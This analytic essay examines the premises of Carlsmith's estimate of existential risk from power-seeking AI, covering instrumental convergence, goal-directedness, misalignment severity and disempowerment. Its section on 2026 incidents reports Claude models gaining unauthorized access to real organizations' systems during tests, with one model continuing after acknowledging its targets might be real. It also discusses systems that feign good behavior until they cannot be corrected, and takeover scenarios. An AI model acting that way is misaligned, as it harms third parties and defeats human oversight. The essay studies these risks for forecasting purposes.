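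Soares noticed something like this at the last step of the three-premise version, where he wrote that he might be "getting a little bitten" by his substitution. If so, he thought, more of his disagreement with Carlsmith belonged under alignment difficulty, partly because he expected the systems people deploy to come from a scarier class. That would move some of the disagreement to a different premise without necessarily changing how much they disagree overall.

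Soares's total would be wrong only if he had used Carlsmith's definition for some numbers and his own for others. Even then, the mistake could not explain most of the gap. To bring 77% down to 5%, Soares's more powerful systems would have to be feasible in only about one in fifteen of the cases where APS systems are. Carlsmith attributed the gap to giving more weight than Soares did to optimistic possibilities about many things, including how easy alignment is and how competently people would respond to problems.

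### Garfinkel on planning and objectives

Soares had said that he was changing the concept, but Garfinkel used Carlsmith's word "planning" and meant something else by it. He wrote that he couldn't see how a feedforward network with frozen weights could plan, however large it was. In a feedforward network, information passes from input to output without looping back. The weights are numbers that training adjusts, and freezing them stops the network from learning.

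Garfinkel describes planning as a way of using simulated rather than real experience to improve a policy, the rule by which a system turns inputs into actions. For example, a person with several errands to run can find a better route by thinking about it first. A feedforward network with frozen weights can't improve in this way, because its policy changes only when its weights do.

Carlsmith replied that they were using different concepts. He is interested in how a system decides what to do in a particular case. A frozen network could simulate the results of several actions and choose one, and he would count this as planning even though the policy stayed the same. He would also count a system that had learned to plan entirely from real experience.

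The difference affects premise 2. Garfinkel thought that a system without planning could in principle match any planner if it had enough experience, though developing such a system would often be far less efficient. Carlsmith thought that some tasks basically require planning in his sense, such as arriving on a new planet and working out how to build a car from unfamiliar materials by a deadline. Yet both men assigned 80% to incentives. Comparing the figures alone can therefore miss a difference in meaning, or an agreement between people whose figures differ.

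Which systems are meant matters even more for premise 3. Garfinkel argued that a system that learned only by trial and error would have to make many clumsy attempts at taking over the world before it became good at it, and that people would notice. Carlsmith answered that a system could learn to plan by trial and error, and then plan something that its training had never rewarded. Garfinkel's argument doesn't rule this out, so a reader who accepted his argument while using Carlsmith's definition of planning would overlook the case that worries Carlsmith most.

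They also disagreed about "objectives". Garfinkel described a couch potato who spends most of his time at home playing video games, considers going to the gym but decides against it, and understands what money and influence are for. The couch potato is a strategically aware planner, but not the single-minded agent that readers imagine when someone mentions an AI system's objectives. Garfinkel worried that the word makes safe behavior seem to depend on a fragile balance, like keeping an object still with thousands of powerful rockets strapped to it.

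Carlsmith agreed that a couch potato qualifies, and said that couch potatoes have objectives too, such as eating snacks and avoiding taxes. A couch potato would also do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so we should ask what he would do if other forms of power were as easy to get. Premise 3 concerns systems that outperform people at tasks such as science, hacking or military strategy, so the relevant comparison is a superintelligent couch potato. But Carlsmith conceded that some excellent scientists resemble couch potatoes in many ways, and that it isn't hard to imagine making them better at science without making them much more interested in power.

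This concession separates an AI system's capability from its ambition. Someone who accepts premise 2 because people will want tireless AI scientists has not yet accepted that those scientists will have goals beyond their work.

Garfinkel gave another example in which a system has a flawed objective but doesn't seek power. Its trainers penalize anything close to violence and also penalize walking through the one door in the training area marked "FIRE EXIT". The system learns to avoid violence everywhere but doesn't generalize from that door to other fire exits, so in a new building it sometimes walks through them, hurting nobody. Carlsmith admitted that such an objective gives much less reason to seek power. His framework deliberately covers both outcomes to achieve and rules to follow, but his prediction about power fits outcomes better, and he said that the distinction needed more work.

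### Weak and strong instrumental convergence

In his June 2026 paper, David Thorstad turns this kind of doubt into a general objection. He argues that the case for catastrophe depends on a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that its leading defenses support only weaker ones. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
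- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The first claim can therefore be true without the second. The third is stronger still, since most people pursue some money but very few try to rule the world.

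He first considers the informal defense that developers will release misaligned systems and that misaligned systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power. His green tea example illustrates that slight misalignment would not lead a system to seek that much power. The systems would have to be severely misaligned, for instance by valuing some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

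Thorstad doubts that training will produce such systems, partly because language models understand moral reasons well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong.

The formal defense comes from a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their model has a finite set of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between them. They show that for most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, keeping more options open is at least as good as closing them off. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so most arrangements favor avoiding it.

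Thorstad raises three objections. First, showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown doesn't show that they want to disempower humanity. It only helps to explain why people might fail to stop an agent that already wants to.

Second, designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favor entering it. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, in which case counting options is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

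Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Garfinkel had made a related point about a toy car that can either start its engine or stay still. Starting the engine opens up far more possible paths, yet training the car to leave the engine off is easy, and adding speeds doesn't make the training harder.

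These objections are convincing against any argument that infers human disempowerment from the theorem alone. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, since he cites related work by Turner only as a formal version of a similar argument. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and accepts that training might produce systems that pursue bad objectives without seeking power.

The GPT-4o example shows that the model can recognize the right answer, but it is weak evidence about what systems will pursue. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand what people want, and he thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. Still, the example does count against the older worry that a system would follow a badly worded instruction because it misunderstood what people meant.

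Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also a stronger claim than Carlsmith's premises. It concerns a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas premise 4 requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. Premise 5 allows the effects of many systems to add up, so no single system has to aim at ruling the world. Carlsmith assigns probabilities to his premises without claiming to have established them. Someone can agree that nobody has shown catastrophic power-seeking to be likely and still assign it a probability high enough to give a total of 5%.

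Thorstad's argument shows that a forecaster can't support the later premises just by observing that power is useful. She also needs a reason to expect objectives that would lead a system to take power at humanity's expense. Carlsmith's main suggestion, in his reply to Garfinkel, was that a system might acquire such an objective early in training, realize that people would correct it, and behave well until they no longer could. But he conceded that this story is fairly specific, and that it leaves open whether to expect such an objective in the first place.

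Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against an earlier paper by Thorstad and one by J. Dmitri Gallow. He considers an agent whose final goals are unknown, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in at least some sense. But it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals, and in those cases the thesis gives no prediction. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

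If Tarsney is right, the prediction about power is more reliable for the systems Soares had in mind than for the weakest ones that Carlsmith includes. A forecaster who relies on it for premise 4 should therefore have had very powerful systems in mind when she estimated premise 1. Tarsney also assumes an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result by its own values. Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require anything this strong. Tarsney's result concerns agents with unknown goals, so it doesn't settle how well developers can train away the tendency to seek power, which he considers unclear.

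### Goal-directedness in Grace's counterarguments

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace had made much the same charge about a broader argument for AI risk. She points out that the "goal-directedness" that economic pressure favors may not be the kind that implies a drive to control everything. Thorstad mostly asks what goal-directed systems would do, but Grace also asks whether people would build the dangerous kind at all, so her objection bears more directly on premise 2.

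In Grace's strong sense, a goal-directed system always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences, given its beliefs, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. In the weak sense, a system just tends to bring about a certain result. Her example is a system made of a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for a new way to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more goal-directed.

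She argues that buyers may prefer systems closer to the weak kind. If a strongly goal-directed system causes trouble whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid it. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Carlsmith can answer part of this, since he doesn't require a system to maximize anything. But his definition requires a system to be consistent enough to support the prediction about power. Grace's tidying robot would not meet that requirement, so it isn't an APS system, and demand for robots like it doesn't support premise 2. If such robots turned out to be good enough for most jobs, premise 2 would become less likely.

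One reply, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, accepts that such systems are possible but expects them only in the first generation of general AI, not among the superintelligent systems that follow. Even if this is true, it might not help much with an estimate that ends in 2070, because it defends premise 2 by moving to more advanced systems. Premise 1 would then have to be about those systems too, and its credence would probably be below 65%.

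Carlsmith's example of building a car on a new planet is a better answer, because it doesn't depend on waiting for superintelligence. A system that only follows fixed rules will struggle in situations nobody has foreseen, and some of the most valuable work in science and engineering involves such situations. The example gives premise 2 less support if people can do this work by combining rule-following systems with human judgment, and do it fast enough to compete.

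## How serious misalignment must be in the third and fourth premises

A forecaster who has settled which AI systems count as APS systems still has to decide how badly one must behave to count as misaligned. Under premise 3, a system is practically PS-misaligned if it would make any unintended effort to gain or keep power once in use, however small. Premise 4 requires the power-seeking to cause more than about $1 trillion of damage in total, which Carlsmith compares to roughly six Hurricane Katrinas.

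By definition, a practically PS-misaligned system will seek power once people start using it. Premise 4 therefore adds only that people do use these systems and that the results are very bad. So the 65% partly reflects how serious a forecaster expects the misalignment to be, which depends on what kind of misalignment she takes premise 3 to have already established.

### Full or practical alignment

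Carlsmith's own views show how much the choice of standard can matter. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, especially if developers keep selecting systems for their test performance without understanding them deeply or controlling their objectives directly. But premise 3 concerns practical PS-alignment, and he gives it only 40%. He finds practical PS-alignment much harder to think about because it depends on a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances, all of which developers can control to some extent.

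He gives no number for the full version. If it were 80%, a reader who remembered the words "very difficult", entered 80% for premise 3 and kept the other five credences would get 10.3% instead of 5.1%. The extra five points would come from cases in which only full PS-alignment is much harder to achieve. In those cases, the systems people use might seek power only in situations that never arise, and so cause none of the damage that premise 4 requires.

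### Any power-seeking or only the dangerous kind

Even practical PS-misalignment covers very different kinds of behavior. Carlsmith lists many behaviors that would count as power-seeking if designers didn't intend them, including making backup copies, misleading people about goals, taking control of factories and overpowering humans. In a footnote, he credits Garfinkel with the example of a robotic police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains amenable to human instruction. Nobody would expect this to end with humanity losing power. Carlsmith accepts that some misaligned power-seeking isn't particularly harmful, even in APS systems, but says he won't try to narrow the term further.

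Another of his footnotes suggests a reason for leaving it broad. He considers defining the problem as catastrophic behavior instead of unintended behavior, but objects that "catastrophic" is too broad, because some catastrophes have nothing to do with power-seeking, and too narrow, because no single act has to be catastrophic in a world where many AI systems share influence. If 10,000 systems each did $100 million of damage, they would together reach the $1 trillion in premise 4, but a minimum applied to each system separately might exclude all of them.

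This is a good reason not to require that each system be catastrophic. But without that requirement, each reader has to choose a minimum severity or use none, and may not make the same choice for premises 3 and 4.

### Motives or circumstances

People often use "misaligned" to describe a system's goals, whereas practical PS-alignment describes how it behaves in the circumstances it encounters. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. His employer pays him for his work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and the law discourages theft. Bob's motives don't match his employer's, but he behaves well. An AI system in Bob's position would be practically PS-aligned, even if it would take the money given the chance.

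A forecaster who judges premise 3 by motives has to allow for safeguards, such as the locked bank account, in premise 4. If she judges it by behavior in actual circumstances, as Carlsmith's definition requires, she has already allowed for them and shouldn't do so again. To see what happens if she loses track of whether she has, suppose, using the probabilities from the flood example, that premise 3 has a probability of 0.6 on the motives reading and 0.3 once she allows for safeguards, and that premise 4 has an overall probability of 0.2.

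| Where the forecaster allows for safeguards | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| In premise 3 only | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.2 |
| In premise 4 only | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| In both | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| In neither | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.4 |

A forecaster can easily count the same consideration twice, because Carlsmith cites some considerations for both premises. He says under premise 3 that regulation makes doubtful systems less attractive to use, and under premise 4 that it gives people a reason to prevent trillion-dollar failures. He also cites limits on what a system can do under both. Citing a factor for both premises can be reasonable, since a limit might stop one system from seeking power and reduce the damage another does. But under premise 4 a forecaster should count only the help that regulation and limits would still give in a world where premise 3 is true despite them.

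### Why the strong reading implies the weak one

The arithmetic of the flood example applies only if the strong reading of premise 3 implies the weak one. It does for each of the pairs above, for the reason already given for serious misalignment. Some invented development times make this easier to see.

Suppose an attractive system that seeks power at all takes at least 1 year to build, and one that seeks power dangerously takes at least 2. Suppose also that a system that never seeks power dangerously takes 10 years to build, and one that never seeks power at all takes 15.

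Premise 3 compares 10 years with 2 on the strong reading, and 15 years with 1 on the weak reading. If 10 against 2 counts as "much harder", so does 15 against 1. The same reasoning applies to full and practical alignment, because every fully PS-aligned system is also practically PS-aligned, so every practically PS-misaligned system is not fully PS-aligned.

The example also shows that the meaning of "misaligned" can shift within premise 3. A reader might require an aligned system never to seek power, even in minor ways, while imagining every misaligned system as dangerous, and so compare 15 years with 2. Systems that seek power only in minor ways then count as neither aligned nor misaligned. This makes premise 3 easier to accept than on the strong reading, even though the reader still thinks of misaligned systems only as dangerous ones.

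### Garfinkel's minimum level of seriousness

Ben Garfinkel noticed that PS-misalignment had no stated minimum severity while filling in his form for Open Philanthropy. He gave premise 3 a probability of 15%, and added that he was a little unsure what counted as PS-misaligned. Some cases seemed relatively mild or benign to him, so he supposed he was "assuming some minimum level of seriousness". Carlsmith replied to many of Garfinkel's comments, but not to this one.

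| Premise | Garfinkel's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 30% | 30% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 24% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 15% | 3.6% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 50% | 1.8% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 30% | 0.54% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 75% | 0.4% |

Garfinkel thought premise 3 was his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. His arguments about it mostly concern very serious misbehavior. He pointed out that a well-behaved personal assistant is a long way from a system that conquers the world. To train one into the other, people would have to keep rewarding clumsy violence or obvious manipulation along the way. If they consistently penalized violence and coercion instead, he thought producing such a system would take an extremely large failure of generalization.

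He also pointed out that planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no normal way of making pants results in pants that explode. He considered it an open question whether building a useful AI system that won't kill everyone is more like making a safe plane or ordinary pants.

Carlsmith liked the example and agreed that training a system to dislike bad forms of power-seeking might work. He called this one of his main sources of optimism. But he was much more worried about the case described earlier, in which a system behaves well only until people can no longer correct it. He also noted that trainers can't penalize everything that resembles power-seeking, because useful systems have to do some of those things, such as acquiring new information.

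Garfinkel's arguments support a low probability for premise 3 if the premise requires severe misalignment, but they provide much less support if slight misalignment is enough. If trainers have to permit some power-seeking and forbid the rest, systems could easily end up going slightly beyond what is permitted without ever becoming violent.

### Whether his fourth answer kept the minimum

Garfinkel's 0.4% is consistent if he kept his minimum level of seriousness in mind both when he assumed premise 3 and when he gave premise 4 a probability of 50%. If he assumed only that systems with some misaligned power-seeking, however mild, were much easier to build than systems with none, his total is too low. The consistent total would be 0.4% divided by r, where r is, as before, the probability that premise 3 holds on the strong reading given that it holds on the weak one. If r were 0.75, the total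 would be about 0.54%.

There is a limit to how large this error could be. Suppose that the high-impact failures of premise 4 happen only if premise 3 holds on the strong reading. Then the probability of those failures, given only the weak reading, can't be greater than r:

P(4 | weak reading of 3) ≤ P(strong reading of 3 | weak reading of 3) = r

On this version of events, Garfinkel put the left-hand side at 50%, so r is at least 0.5 and the consistent total is at most about 0.8%, which is still less than a sixth of Carlsmith's 5.1%.

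The limit is higher if many mild failures can add up to $1 trillion, because premise 4 could then be true without the strong reading of premise 3. The weak reading could then be up to 100% likely. Replacing Garfinkel's 15% with 100% and keeping his other figures gives 0.30 × 0.80 × 1 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.75, or 2.7%. So a slip between these two premises could have made his total at most about seven times too low, which wouldn't account for the whole difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

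There is some evidence that he kept the minimum. Much of his summary of the argument, near the start of the Open Philanthropy form, uses his own term, "misaligned power-granting action". He defined it as an action that has a good chance of giving an AI agent substantial power over some humans, and that strongly conflicts with what the system's designers or users want. The words "substantial" and "strongly" both set a minimum. Carlsmith said the summary basically matched what he had meant. Even this definition may not exclude the robotic police officer, since pinning someone to the ground involves substantial power over at least one human.

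There is also some evidence against this. Garfinkel wrote that he was very unsure what to imagine when he thought of an APS system causing $1 trillion of damage. It might be a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slowed economic growth, and he thought some of these would require more frightening forms of misalignment than others. This was part of why he found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. His uncertainty suggests that he had a range of severities in mind when he judged premise 4, some of which may have been below the minimum he had used for premise 3, but his review doesn't settle the question.

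### Asking about power-seeking directly

Garfinkel also suggested asking directly how likely an APS system is to be PS-misaligned, which he found easier than relying on instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence predicts power-seeking only from systems that are already misaligned in some way, so anyone who relies on it has to estimate both how likely an APS system is to be misaligned at all and how likely a misaligned one is to be PS-misaligned.

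Carlsmith replied that this might well be better. As he described it, the traditional argument is that a system will seek power unless its objectives are exactly right, which is hard to achieve. He thought this argument might be "unnecessarily circuitous", particularly because developers could focus on removing the tendency to seek power and accept other flaws.

The direct question would prevent one kind of slip. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability that an APS system is misaligned, because almost any system will have some flaw, such as occasionally walking through fire exits. If she then imagines only systems with badly wrong goals and gives a 50% probability that a misaligned system seeks power, her answer is 45%. But if only one in ten of the systems she first counted as misaligned would seek power, the right answer is 9%.

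However, the direct question wouldn't set a minimum level of seriousness. Premise 3 is already about PS-misalignment, and Garfinkel was still unsure what to count under it.

### Genetically engineered humans

If "misalignment" is defined weakly enough, a claim about it becomes almost certain but gives almost no reason to expect catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed this with a comparison to genetically engineered humans. He was commenting on researcher Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence for misaligned, power-seeking AI.

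Barnett asked whether some genetically engineered humans would have misaligned goals. If "misaligned" means only that their goals differ from everyone else's, then some obviously would, since people routinely want money and status for themselves and take care of their own families. If it means wanting to cause destruction or suffering for its own sake, he thought some presumably would too, though he was less certain. Some would presumably also seek power. But none of this shows that genetically engineered humans are an existential risk. He thought it highly questionable whether they would kill everyone else, even if they were smarter and better coordinated, and he thought nearly the whole argument depends on this step.

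One commenter replied that Barnett's reasoning was strange, because a misaligned entity basically doesn't care whether people live or die, whereas genetically engineered humans would love other people and make friends with them. This is a much stronger sense of "misaligned" than the one Barnett was using when he said the answer was obvious. Both could be right, because nearly every powerful agent has goals that differ from other people's, and an agent that cared nothing for human life would be far more dangerous than most.

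Barnett's comparison is effective against anyone who takes "some AI systems will be misaligned" as a large step toward catastrophe, but less effective against Carlsmith. Premise 3 compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, so it isn't obviously true even on a weak reading, and Carlsmith has separate premises for the step that Barnett questions. Barnett has also argued that AI systems with unaligned goals could benefit people if they had legal rights, because they could get jobs and trade. This argument is a reason to lower the credences in the later premises, but it doesn't require a low credence in premise 3.

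### The incidents of 2026

Hadshar found evidence that AI systems can develop misaligned goals, but no clear examples of power-seeking. More recent events are better candidates for such examples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

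Under Carlsmith's definition, the stock-trading system that lost money because of a false belief was not misaligned. The incidents looked similar at first. In July 2026, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify an action. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

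The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion only about 1% of the time.

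The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the outside systems were real. At one point in the incident, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It mostly stopped only when the researchers told it unambiguously that it was dealing with the real internet.

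Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers replayed the incident with clues that its actions were unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but it carried on in most replays.

### A false belief or a bad objective

One way to tell whether a false belief or a bad objective caused a behavior is to correct the belief. If the belief was the only cause, the behavior should stop. By this test, Opus 4.7 looks more like the stock trader, since clues about authorization made a large difference. But a system that gave enough weight to avoiding harm to outsiders would have checked its assumption, and Opus 4.7 almost never did. Mythos 5 does worse. A system that continues after accepting that its target may be real gives too little weight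 to other people's interests, which is a problem with its objectives.

But Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it could no longer doubt that the internet was real, so its belief mattered too. Its commitment to the task also seems to have influenced that belief. When researchers paused replays soon after it settled on its plan, it usually admitted that its actions might affect real systems, but it admitted this far less often later in the incident. In his stock-trading example, Carlsmith assumes that objectives and beliefs go wrong separately. He acknowledges that he has no rigorous way to tell the two kinds of failure apart, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

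Carlsmith suggests that, if necessary, people could stop talking about alignment and ask instead about unintended behavior, or about catastrophic behavior, whatever its cause. That would avoid the problem of beliefs but not the problem of severity, because the incidents were clearly unintended but clearly not catastrophic.

### Whether the models sought power

Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include hacking and gaining unauthorized sources of information. The tests asked the models to break into a fictional target, so some of this behavior was intended, but breaking into other organizations' systems was not.

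Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. That doesn't rule out power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, because he is mainly concerned with systems that seek power as a means to something else. His grid controller would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers, even if its only goal were to supply town A.

The incidents lack the features that make power-seeking dangerous to humanity. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or to coordinate with other AI systems. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon the task. The incidents therefore count as misaligned power-seeking if the term includes any unintended effort to gain access or control, but not if it requires resisting human control or trying to keep power permanently.

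### What the incidents show about premise 3

Even on the weak reading, the incidents are only indirect evidence for premise 3, because they don't show how hard it is to build a better-behaved system. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and its choice between them is more relevant. One version included some early training tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when something legitimately blocked its way. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

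Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, and thinks it probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. This is a small example of what premise 3 describes, a less aligned system that was more attractive to use. But it doesn't show that the better-behaved version was *much* harder to develop. Anthropic had already built it, and at the time the two versions seemed to differ only slightly in how often they misbehaved. A later experiment with a wider range of such tasks reduced biased reasoning considerably.

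The incidents also reveal more about the models' motives than about how they would behave in their usual circumstances. They happened during tests that instructed the models to carry out cyberattacks and lacked the safeguards that accompany released models. Anthropic thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. If that is right, the incidents are better evidence that full PS-alignment is hard than that practical PS-alignment is hard. They fall far short of premise 4, which requires systems in use to do $1 trillion of damage.

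### How far the estimate should move

Suppose that the incidents nevertheless convince a forecaster that premise 3 is true on the weak reading. The numbers from the flood example show how much this should change her estimate. Let W be the weak reading of premise 3, with a probability of 0.6, S the strong reading, with a probability of 0.3, and B the catastrophe, with a probability of 0.2. As before, B requires S. Once she learns that W is true:

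P(B | W) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

The probability of catastrophe rises from 0.2 to 1/3. It would rise to 2/3 only if she learned that S was true. But she could easily describe what she has learned by saying that AI systems have turned out to be misaligned. If she then treats premise 3 as settled and keeps a figure for the later premises that she chose with dangerous systems in mind, she will mistakenly get 2/3.

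The same mistake is possible with weaker evidence. If the incidents only raise her probability for W from 0.6 to 0.8, and are no evidence of how serious misalignment tends to be, then her probability for B should rise to 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. Multiplying 0.8 by 2/3 instead gives 0.53. If she was already 98% sure of W, confirming it should barely change her probability for B.

However, incidents are usually some evidence of how serious misalignment is, so they can change r. If every known case is mild, that is some reason to think that misalignment is usually mild. In the example, if r fell from 0.5 to 0.3 as the forecaster became certain of W, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.2, the same as before. But Anthropic described these incidents as more severe than the behavior it had reported before, and someone who saw this as a trend might reasonably raise r.

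Carlsmith's figures illustrate the size of the error in his estimate. If his 40% for premise 3 is on the strong reading and r is 0.7, the invented value used earlier, then the weak reading has a probability of about 57%. Learning that the weak reading is true should raise the 40% to 70% and his total from 5.1% to about 9%. Treating premise 3 as certain would instead raise the total to 12.8%.

The same incidents might also lower the probability of premise 4. Carlsmith doubts that premise partly because he expects a good number of warning shots before any really high-impact failure, so the premise would be true only if people failed to respond to them adequately. Anthropic called the incidents "valuable warning shots" and has since added new tests and monitoring. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude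 Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

That is an improvement, but about a third of runs is still a lot. One company's response is also limited evidence about how the rest of the world would react. If a forecaster lowered premise 4 from 65% to 50% because of that response, and raised premise 3 to 70% because of the incidents, Carlsmith's total would be about 6.9%.

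## Damage, disempowerment and catastrophe in the last three premises

Premise 4 is about damage, premise 5 about power, and premise 6 about the value of humanity's future. These often go together, but AI systems could do enormous damage without gaining much power, or gain power without doing damage. People could also lose power without the future becoming much worse.

### What $1 trillion of damage looks like

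For scale, Carlsmith notes that Chernobyl cost about $770 billion in 2021 dollars, and Covid-19 about $16 trillion in the United States alone. The threshold for premise 4 falls between the two. But two failures that cost the same can differ completely in whether they actively resist being stopped. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work to defeat any attempt to stop it.

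Besides the financial crash, pandemic and growth-slowing policy already mentioned, Ben Garfinkel's examples on his Open Philanthropy form included wrecked infrastructure, the collapse of a very valuable company, and political unrest.

Very different kinds of misalignment could satisfy premise 4. A trading system might cause a crash by secretly borrowing more than its owners allowed to make a larger profit. A system that advises a government might exaggerate its own usefulness to keep its position, and so slow the country's growth a little every year. A system that released a pathogen to weaken the people trying to shut it down would have to be indifferent to mass death. Of these, only the system that released the pathogen seems at all close to taking over the world.

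The damage can also build up slowly. At $50 billion a year, it would reach $1 trillion in 20 years, perhaps without any single event that people would call a disaster.

A credence in premise 5 has to be an average over all these cases, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster's product will be too large if she pictures financial crashes when she judges premise 4, because they seem likely, but engineered pandemics when she judges premise 5, because they seem dangerous.

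It isn't obvious which kinds of damage make disempowerment more likely. A deliberate attack would reveal worse misalignment than a slow drain on growth, but it would also provoke a stronger response. Carlsmith expects frightening failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans, and he cites the nuclear accidents that made countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power. A slow drain might never provoke such measures.

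Garfinkel said he would rather skip premise 4 and estimate the probability of permanent disempowerment directly. His 50% for premise 4 and 30% for premise 5 imply a 15% chance that both are true, given the first three premises. Carlsmith's 65% and 40% imply 26%. A direct estimate would replace each pair with one number and remove the need to decide what counts as $1 trillion of damage.

### Outgrowing humanity without damaging it

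Carlsmith agreed that there was "some ambiguity" in premise 4, and added an example that makes the problem worse. AI systems might "outgrow" human institutions without causing any damage. They might develop a thriving economy of their own and then go to space much faster than humans, which could leave humanity with very little power.

This makes the step from premise 4 to premise 5 fail. Premise 5 is about the same power-seeking that causes the damage in premise 4, so a scenario without damage adds nothing to the product. Whether there is damage depends on the definition. A weak reading includes the loss of resources that people would otherwise have come to control, while a strong reading includes only the destruction or disruption of things people already have.

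To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that premises 1 to 3 are true and that events could then unfold in 100 equally likely ways. In 50 of them, power-seeking systems destroy more than $1 trillion of value, and humanity loses power in 20 of those 50. In another 10, humanity loses power to AI systems that outgrow it without destroying anything. The probability of disempowerment is therefore 0.30.

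| Reading of "damage" used to judge premise 4 | Reading assumed for premise 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.6) | Weak (0.5) | 0.30 |
| Strong (0.5) | Strong (0.4) | 0.20 |
| Strong (0.5) | Weak (0.5) | 0.25 |
| Weak (0.6) | Strong (0.4) | 0.24 |

Both inconsistent products are too low, unlike in the flood example, because outgrowing leads to disempowerment more reliably than destruction does. The figure furthest from 0.30 is the 0.20 from a forecaster who uses the strong reading consistently. It is a correct estimate of the probability that destruction and disempowerment both happen, but it leaves out a third of the cases she is presumably worried about.

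Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two could cover these cases, but only if the AI systems had built their economy against their designers' intentions.

### Unclear cases of disempowerment

A forecaster who skips premise 4 relies even more on the word "disempowerment", which Garfinkel thought was the concept in the report that most needed clarifying. He was sure that some cases counted, such as AI systems killing everyone, or an AI government that imprisons or severely persecutes people and ignores what they want.

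Carlsmith replied that these were close to the scenarios he mainly imagines. He would add scenarios in which nobody persecutes humans, but humans lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their aims, especially on the cosmic scale he expects would otherwise have been possible. He said humans would have very little "resource-weighted influence" over the future compared with what they could have had. By that standard, people could keep everything they now own and still be disempowered if AI systems took the rest of the galaxy.

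Garfinkel's main example of an unclear case was the world of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes this world as a future in which uploaded human minds, or "ems", run an economy too fast for ordinary humans to compete in, and competition leaves mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Garfinkel asked whether humanity would have lost power if developers had created the ems by training AI systems to imitate humans very well, and he could see a case for either answer.

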